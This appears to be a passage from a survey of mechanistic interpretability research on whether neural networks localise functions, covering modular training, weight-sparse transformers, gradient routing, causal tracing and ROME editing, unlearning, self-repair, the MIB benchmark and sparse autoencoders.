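The 1% in the table is what guessing would score, since there are 100 possible answers. This isn't surprising, because nothing requires a mask for the first pair to keep the second pair's inputs connected. The 94% is more informative, because it means the network could still do the second addition without the weights it needed for the first, so it had mostly learned addition twice. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, gave an even clearer result, scoring 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

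Whether these networks meet the dedication requirement depends on how we describe their functions. For example, one part is dedicated to adding the first pair, but two parts perform addition. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks tend to develop specialised parts but not to reuse them, and that whether operations share a part depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

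Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers whose removal mainly harmed one class, whereas removing one of Hod and colleagues' clusters rarely had this effect. The results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues searched for weights that served a chosen class, while Hod and colleagues tested whatever groups the clustering produced. Two classes can also share a neuron while relying on different weights into it.

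In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to tasks that combine two rules. A model saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape was both inside another and touching it. The model could check the two conditions separately or learn a single template for the combination.

Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to find a subnetwork that detects whether one shape is inside the other and ignores whether they touch. If the model checks the two conditions separately, this subnetwork should succeed when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and do worse when it breaks the "touching" rule. With the subnetwork removed, the rest of the model should show the opposite pattern. If the model uses a single template, neither difference should appear.

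They tested three image model designs and a small language model, which had to find sentences that broke rules of grammar. Each task combined two rules. Many models had separate subnetworks for the two rules, though most did not divide the task perfectly. Language models that had first trained on general text divided their tasks more consistently. These results are perhaps the best evidence in this group that ordinary training can give the steps of a task separate locations, because the models only ever had to apply the two rules together.

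However, a mask can be misleading, because some of the many possible masks may produce a subnetwork that performs a function the intact network never performs separately. A better test is to remove the subnetwork and check whether the remaining weights still do the other subtask, since nobody trains them to do it.

### Whether separate wiring produces separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modular wiring doesn't in general guarantee specialised functions, however they measured specialisation. They tested this in small networks whose structure they could control precisely. The question matters because, if separate wiring were enough to produce separate functions, engineers could make networks easier to understand by building them in blocks.

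Béna and Goodman found that specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and that it was more likely when resources were very limited. Suppose two modules each receive one digit and can exchange messages. If both have plenty of neurons and a wide channel between them, each can work out both digits, and an ordinary training score doesn't penalise this. With few neurons and a narrow channel, they have less capacity to duplicate this work, which might be why limited resources favour specialisation. They also found that specialisation changes over time, depending on when information flows between modules and how much can flow, so a module might have a specialised function at one moment and not at another.

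Separable features may not be enough to produce modules either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things. Their units responded to mixtures of the two unless training also reduced the mutual information between two groups of units, which is how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. When training did reduce it, the groups specialised first in function and later in wiring.

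Penalising connections between clusters has had mixed results. Filan and colleagues made small networks more clusterable this way with little loss of accuracy, but a lower n-cut doesn't show that the clusters perform different functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusters reduces accuracy and doesn't give them meaningful roles. The paper's alternative, making groups of neurons compete for inputs, kept accuracy close to normal and produced groups whose activity correlated with the input's class.

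### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to localise functions by giving each neuron very few connections, since a neuron with few inputs is less able to mix unrelated information. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

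The researchers measured localisation with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it while every other node stayed at its average activity. The nodes were individual neurons and single channels of the attention heads and residual stream. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

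The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections have no role in this task.

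Another circuit determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. The model should therefore misclassify long nested lists as flat, and Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake. This successful prediction is better evidence for their explanation than the size of the circuit, because it concerns inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

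Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Concepts in the sparse models were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks, though this happened less than in dense models. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

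The comparison with dense models counts neurons and channels, so it would miss any equally small circuit made of directions in a dense model. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and a dense model's. When they changed a channel for quotation mark type in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. These results are preliminary, and training the sparse model to match the dense one may have created some of the correspondence.

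### Choosing where a network learns

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues decide before training which part of a network should learn something. Each training example normally produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. An example about viruses, for instance, might adjust only a chosen group of neurons.

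In the simplest experiment, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, to check whether it also contained information about 0 to 4. The decoder reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blurred picture for every 0 to 4. This tests whether a function also appears elsewhere in the network more directly than removing the intended part does.

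They also routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a language model with 700 million weights. After removing those neurons, they retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two examples of virology. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Text | Rise in loss after removal | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
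| Ordinary educational text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Removing the neurons initially harmed performance on ordinary text more than on virology, so they were clearly also used for other things. The difference after retraining suggests that some knowledge of virology was harder to recover, but this is much weaker evidence of a part dedicated to virology than the digit experiment gave for a part dedicated to digits.

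Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Examples labelled as part of the chosen subject update only the weights dedicated to that subject. Some other examples run with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples train the whole network as usual. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer to Spanish.

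To measure how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned, the researchers compared it with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers removed the dedicated weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. However, all the models were small, with at most 64 million weights.

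In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the method localised knowledge of biology, but the model needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. After this knowledge was removed, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn it, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed needed only 50 steps.

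*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each chosen subject to every MLP. Text on a subject always trains its module and sometimes the shared core. The performance score is the fraction of ordinary training a normal model would need to predict the text equally well. In a small model trained on children's stories, the score for stories about alien encounters was 0.99 with their module on. For stories about deadlines, the score was 0.61 with their module off, close to the 0.65 of a model never trained on them.

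A score of 0.61 is far from zero because a story about a deadline mostly requires the same grammar and vocabulary as any other story. The module seems to contain what is specific to the subject, while the core provides most of the ability to write the story, so no single part contains the whole ability. On ordinary stories the score was 0.94, slightly lower than the 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. Models with up to 5 billion weights behaved similarly, but Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap a lot.

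### Localised hardware

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) propose changing the hardware instead of the training. They point out that current chips exchange large amounts of information quickly, which favours densely connected networks. On machines with slower communication but more capable individual units, designers would have to rely on more local computation. Seet and colleagues expect this to make models easier to interpret, by analogy with decision trees and models that add up the separate effects of their inputs.

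They report no experiments, so they have not measured localisation, how much it reduces performance, or whether functions also appear outside their intended parts. The closest evidence they cite is a training method by Ziming Liu and colleagues that penalises connections between distant neurons. It made small networks more modular and only slightly reduced their performance, although the neurons' positions were arbitrary.

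Béna and Goodman found that modular wiring often fails to produce specialised functions, which is a reason to doubt that slow communication would be enough to produce them. Roland and colleagues mention an experiment in which penalising connections between clusters made circuits smaller but did not increase specialisation. Seet and colleagues' example of a capable system with slow communication is the brain, which they admit is difficult to interpret.

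### Networks trained without this pressure

The experiments with sparse transformers and gradient routing changed the training to localise functions, so their success can't show where functions are located in ordinary networks. But it is some evidence that a transformer can work well without spreading every function over most of its parts. Shilov and colleagues' figure of 5 to 6% is a better guide to the extra compute needed for separation than Gao and colleagues' figure of 100 to 1,000 times, which partly reflects training methods and chips that suit dense networks.

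Gradient routing mostly separates subjects such as Spanish or biology, whereas a functional analysis usually splits a task into steps. A network could keep all its biology in one module and still have no identifiable part for any step in answering a biology question. Gao and colleagues' circuits are more relevant to functional analysis. Their long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may count brackets in a similar way, though a different way of counting could fail on the same lists.

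After using gradient routing to dedicate some of a model's weights to Spanish, Shilov and colleagues gave it Spanish text without restricting which weights could change. The text mainly adjusted the weights already dedicated to Spanish. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that once part of a network is useful for a subject, it reduces the errors on similar text, so training puts less pressure on other parts to learn the same thing. If so, ordinary training may preserve a division of labour once one exists, even though it doesn't reliably create one.

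## Finding and changing functions in trained language models

The claim that a language model stores the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 6 could mean any of three things. The layer's activity may carry the information, so that an experimenter could copy it into another run. The model may need the layer to answer correctly. Or editing the layer may be a good way to change the answer. Researchers have often taken evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

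The copying network from the dispute about dormant pathways shows that changing a unit can change a network's output even when that unit normally contributes nothing to it. Its three hidden units have activities x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second plus the third.

| Hidden unit | Carries x | Removing it changes the output | Changing it can change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
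| Second | No | No | Yes |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Experiments on stored facts suggest that the three can come apart in large language models too.

### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model to find which internal states matter for such answers.

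1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenters record every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one state, at one token and one layer, to its value in the clean run. The rest of the calculation then continues from there.

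If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one state raises it to 0.5. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.4, so restoring that state recovers half of the lost probability.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is expected because the model is about to answer there. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention output only 1.6.

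Meng and colleagues then restored states while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers lost their effect, but higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

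Causal tracing provides evidence that a state carries information, but it doesn't show that the model needs that state, because the experimenters never remove it from a normal run.

### How an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing weights with a method called ROME. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key, k, is the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces, averaged over several short texts. They search for a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer, and then change the weights so that k produces v:

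new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records how the entries of keys vary together in ordinary text, and is meant to protect other memories. Suppose a memory has only two keys, (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre, and its values are single numbers. We want to change the Space Needle's value from 5 to 8.

| Weights | Value for the Space Needle | Value for the Louvre |
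|---|---|---|
| Original, (5, 2) | 5 | 4.6 |
| Edit that ignores C, (8, 2) | 8 | 6.4 |
| ROME's edit, (8, −0.25) | 8 | 4.6 |

Raising only the first weight would also change the Louvre's value, because the two keys overlap. ROME lowers the second weight to cancel that change. A real memory has far more keys than dimensions, so the cancellation can't be perfect.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time after an edit with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6%, so the test hardly distinguishes ROME, which is based on an account of memory, from a method that isn't. ROME's formula also doesn't require the old value to contain the old fact. If the Space Needle's value had been 0, ROME would still have set it to 8. As with the edited lookup table, a successful edit therefore doesn't show whether the layer stored the fact before.

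### Whether tracing predicts where edits succeed

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two kinds of evidence fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. Their main measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

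(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing reveals where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the recommended layer for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

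Those percentages slightly exaggerate the result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation remained unexplained. It helped most when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

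Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activity carries a fact, which need not be the best place to change it. This is plausible because every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same stream. If five layers each add 1 in favour of Seattle, a single layer edited to add 6 in favour of Paris will outweigh them, even if it is not one of the five.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. They picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false. Steering the model by adding a simple direction to these heads improved its answers much more than doing the same to 16 random heads. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

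They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but edits to random heads often did too. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits were each enough, though none of those five heads had carried much information about truth. The chosen heads seem to have done better earlier because the edits were weak. They may still carry the model's own information about truth, but being able to make the model truthful by editing them is no reason to think they do.

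### Better tests of an edit

Hase's result might mean only that causal tracing identifies the wrong parts of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that methods that measure effects on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact and format it as an answer. They looked instead for the parts that first retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

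Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, to change which sports the models associated with particular athletes. Edits to the retrieval layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the other edits did, by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers when the edit was in the retrieval layers, but as much as 63% when causal tracing had chosen the location.

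So location did matter when an edit had to do more than change the answer to the original prompt. But when the edit covered every athlete in a sport at once, most ways of choosing the location worked about equally well, and retraining was informative for only one of the tasks.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that the researchers changed the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by choosing where the facts would be stored. They first trained two language models on questions about fictitious authors. They then taught each model about some further authors while changing only a random 10% of the vectors that its MLPs add to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to make the model forget those further authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

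Four unlearning methods worked no better when applied where the target facts were stored than when applied in the wrong place. The models differed little in how well they forgot those facts and kept the rest, and no p-value was below 0.3. This is stronger evidence than Hase's because the location of the facts was known. An experimenter who inferred the location from the success of the edit would have been wrong about half the time.

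Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable view of localisation. They used a form of gradient routing to store the personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. A score of 0.5 means a method doesn't favour the storing weights over the others, and 1 means it always changes the storing weights more. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. When the researchers restricted a simple method to the correct weights, it scored 0.915.

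They then retrained the models briefly on other people's details and asked for the forgotten addresses 200 times. The method with access to the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. The methods also differed in how they trained the model to forget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location as Lee's does.

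The two results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured what a model still produced after unlearning but did not try to recover the facts. A model can stop producing a fact because the fact is gone or because something else now suppresses it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning tends to create neurons that suppress the target knowledge while leaving the original neurons intact. If so, changing almost any region may be enough to hide a fact, though removing it may require changing the right region. Testing Lee's random regions with an attack like Boglioni's would help settle this.

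Such experiments meet the identification requirement by design, so they can't show that ordinary training meets it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary dense models may not be very localised, which is what Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected.

### Causal tracing in newer models

*Moir* (2026) uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in six models, and finds the strongest effects in layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing and direct tests of where edits succeed both point to MLPs in the early to middle layers of these models, at the last token of the subject.

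This agreement doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. A region can have both the largest average tracing effects and the best average editing results, even if tracing a particular fact gives no further help in choosing where to edit it.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three examples, and the same stored fact might become available at different points when the model reads different sentences. Even so, tracing just one of these prompts would not have justified assigning the fact itself to a layer.

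It is also doubtful whether successful edits change stored facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer even when the question is negated. After an edit that makes "XX is" continue with "YY", "XX is not" tends to continue with "YY" as well. A model whose stored fact had changed should not give the new answer after a negation, so these edits may instead link a name to a word.

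### Self-repair

Ablation tests the remaining claim, that a behaviour depends on a part, but it can miss a part that has a backup. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied factual recall in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, so training with parts missing can't be the whole explanation.

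Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that self-repair also happens when single heads are removed, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and some of it didn't involve a backup.

One source of recovery after a head is removed was the rescaling step before a transformer's output. Suppose the residual stream has a strength of 4 in the direction of the right answer and 3 in a perpendicular direction, and the model divides both by their joint length, √(4² + 3²) = 5. The answer gets 0.8. If a head that supplied 3 of the 4 is removed, the answer would get 0.2 if the model still divided by 5, but the length has fallen to about 3.16, so it gets 0.32. Rescaling has undone about a fifth of the damage without any other part taking over the head's function.

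Another source was neurons that normally lower the answer's score. If a head adds 4 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, together they add 3. Without the head, the neuron may stay inactive, so the total falls by 3 instead of 4. Rushing and Nanda called this anti-erasure.

Only a real backup counts against the dedication requirement, because rescaling and anti-erasure just make a head look less important than it is. None of these effects conflicts with the existence requirement, but they make identification harder, because a small ablation effect might mean either that a part does little or that something compensated for its removal.

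### Heads that serve several tasks

Dedication also requires each part to have only one function. In a 2024 paper, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a circuit for one task is also useful for another. They compared GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification with its circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

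The model was only 49.6% accurate on the colour task. Some heads that helped it rule out the wrong name in the first task didn't do the equivalent in the second. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the first task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence of a shared function than the overlap alone, because the researchers used an account of one task to correct the model's mistakes in another.

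These heads clearly fail the dedication requirement if we describe their functions as "naming the recipient" and "naming the colour". But one of these heads may have the same function in both tasks if we describe that function as "copying the word that earlier heads have selected". We had the same problem with the microprocessor's transistors, and we can't determine which description to use from an ablation on a single task.

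### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each new localisation method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights.

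One track of the benchmark concerns circuits. If m is how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the answer for a contrasting input, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every part ablated. If the full network prefers the correct answer by 4, the empty one by 0 and the circuit by 3, then f is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole network, and measure its average distance from 1. A method does well if even its small circuits behave like the full model.

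The benchmark also includes a model with a planted circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. Higher is better, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, indirect objects (distance) | Llama-3.1, arithmetic (distance) | Llama-3.1, harder science questions (distance) | Planted circuit (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
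| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | Too slow | Too slow | 0.28 |
| Refined edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and MLPs | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The best methods therefore find small circuits that behave very much like the model, though less so on harder questions. The last column is more worrying, because patching each edge gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but ranked the edges of the planted circuit worse than random scores did. This may be partly because the method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination. A method whose circuits reproduce one model's behaviour almost perfectly can therefore fail to find a circuit that we know is there.

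A companion score rises as a circuit prefers the correct answer more strongly, even when its preference is stronger than the model's. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 3.20 for indirect object identification in Gemma-2, where matching the model at every circuit size would give 1. Circuits that exceed the model in this way leave out whatever normally restrains its preference for the answer. They may be useful for improving the model's performance, but they describe how it works poorly.

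The other track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable in an algorithm, so it is a closer test of the identification requirement. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a 1. The experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replaces the proposed part's activity with its activity on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the part holds the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

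Even at the best layer, the best method in the original benchmark produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2. But on the easier science questions, distributed alignment search located the position of the correct option with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1. Features from sparse autoencoders, which represent activity as a sum of learned patterns, were no better than ordinary neurons.

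The low scores for the carry may mean that the methods missed the variable, or that the models don't add by carrying. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a single algorithm. If they are right, no method should find a part that holds the carry, and a low score is the correct result.

Researchers improved several of these scores in the shared task, a competition based on the benchmark. For example, new non-linear methods raised the average accuracy for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find features that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown with random networks. A simpler, less flexible method did equally well, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

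### Circuits that change with the data

The shared task also showed one reason why circuits change with the data. One team noticed that the same edge could seem to support the correct answer on one sample of a task (a positive score) and oppose it on another (a negative score). The team drew many samples and discarded edges whose sign wasn't consistent. The resulting circuits were among the closest matches to the full models.

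Filtering makes a circuit more stable, but it doesn't settle the other choices that Mahale varied. Arad and colleagues also found no clearly best method, because the ranking depended on the measure. For now, a report that a circuit performs a task in a language model should include the data, type of ablation and measure used, since another reasonable choice might have produced a different circuit.

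### Circuit tracing

A circuit for a whole task averages over many prompts, whereas circuit tracing, a method researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, explains a model's answer to a single prompt. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of learned features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and graph how these features affect one another and the answer.

In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph includes features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. One would expect this result if the model first identified the state and then its capital, and it ties the intermediate step to features that experimenters can detect and change.

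Anthropic's researchers report that they found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains error terms for unexplained activity. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the original model to check that it works as the graph suggests. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". This leaves out much of what we would want to explain about a task such as indirect object identification, which mainly consists of finding the right word to copy.

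## Which units to treat as the parts of a network

The Texas features in the circuit that links Dallas to Austin are parts of a trained substitute for the model's MLPs. When a function seems to have no location among the neurons and attention heads, researchers can always define new parts like these and search among those, so the claim that a function is localised may no longer rule anything out.

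Sutter and colleagues found an algorithm even in random networks, but they used non-linear translations trained to match that algorithm. Most methods for constructing parts work without a target algorithm. They divide a network by some general standard, such as using few parts at a time, and researchers look for functions afterwards. A match is then more significant because a function can fail to match any part.

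### Superposition

Many researchers stopped treating single neurons as the parts of a network because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for this was superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which can be negative, but has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

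first feature (1, 0)
second feature (−0.5, 0.87)
third feature (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they interfere. For directions of length 1, we calculate it by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the first two features have a cosine of 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The other pairs have the same cosine. Perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0 and wouldn't interfere, but in two dimensions only two directions can be perpendicular to each other.

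| Active features | The two numbers | Strength of first | Strength of second | Strength of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, the next layer can recover it perfectly by setting negative strengths to zero. If two are active, each appears at half its true strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together. If the features are active independently, two or more coincide on only 0.7% of inputs when each is active on 5% of them, but on half of all inputs when each is active half the time.

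The two numbers therefore fail the dedication requirement, while the three directions can still meet the identification requirement. But these directions are less independent than the ones Geiger and colleagues found by rotation. Adding 1 along the first direction also lowers each of the other two strengths by 0.5, so an experimenter can't change one feature while keeping the other two fixed.

Interference also affects the weights. A later neuron that responds to the second feature will receive −0.5 from the first, whether or not that connection is useful to the network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. These weights can connect two features that are never active together, so even someone with a perfect list of features could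 mistake an interference weight for part of a circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a trained model that tries to undo superposition by rewriting a network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the activity, it computes a strength aᵢ for each entry, never below zero, and multiplies each strength by that entry's direction dᵢ. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is

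x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the entries, which favours using few of them. Some versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

With λ = 0.1 and a dictionary of our three directions, the activity (−0.5, 0.87) needs only one entry with a strength of 1, for a loss of 0.1. Using the two original numbers would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a loss of 0.137. The penalty therefore favours the three features, but it also distorts them a little, because lowering the strength from 1 to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.0975 despite creating a small error.

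Researchers choose how many entries the dictionary has, and the features change with that number. In Anthropic's work on a one-layer language model, a small dictionary had one feature for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. It can reveal a distinction that the researchers had missed, as it did here, but it can also produce features that have no separate role in the network.

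Suppose a network represents French and mathematics by perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when its subject comes up. Representing a French mathematics lesson then takes two dictionary entries, with a total strength of 2. If the dictionary has room for a single "French mathematics" entry pointing halfway between them, that entry can represent the lesson alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The extra entry therefore lowers the loss even if the network always treats the two subjects separately.

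In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. When they added entries from large dictionaries to small ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others, so some entries in the large dictionaries could be divided further.

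The second autoencoder has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the first, so we shouldn't assume that its units are the real ones either. But this strengthens their conclusion. They recommend looking for canonical units in another way or choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task.

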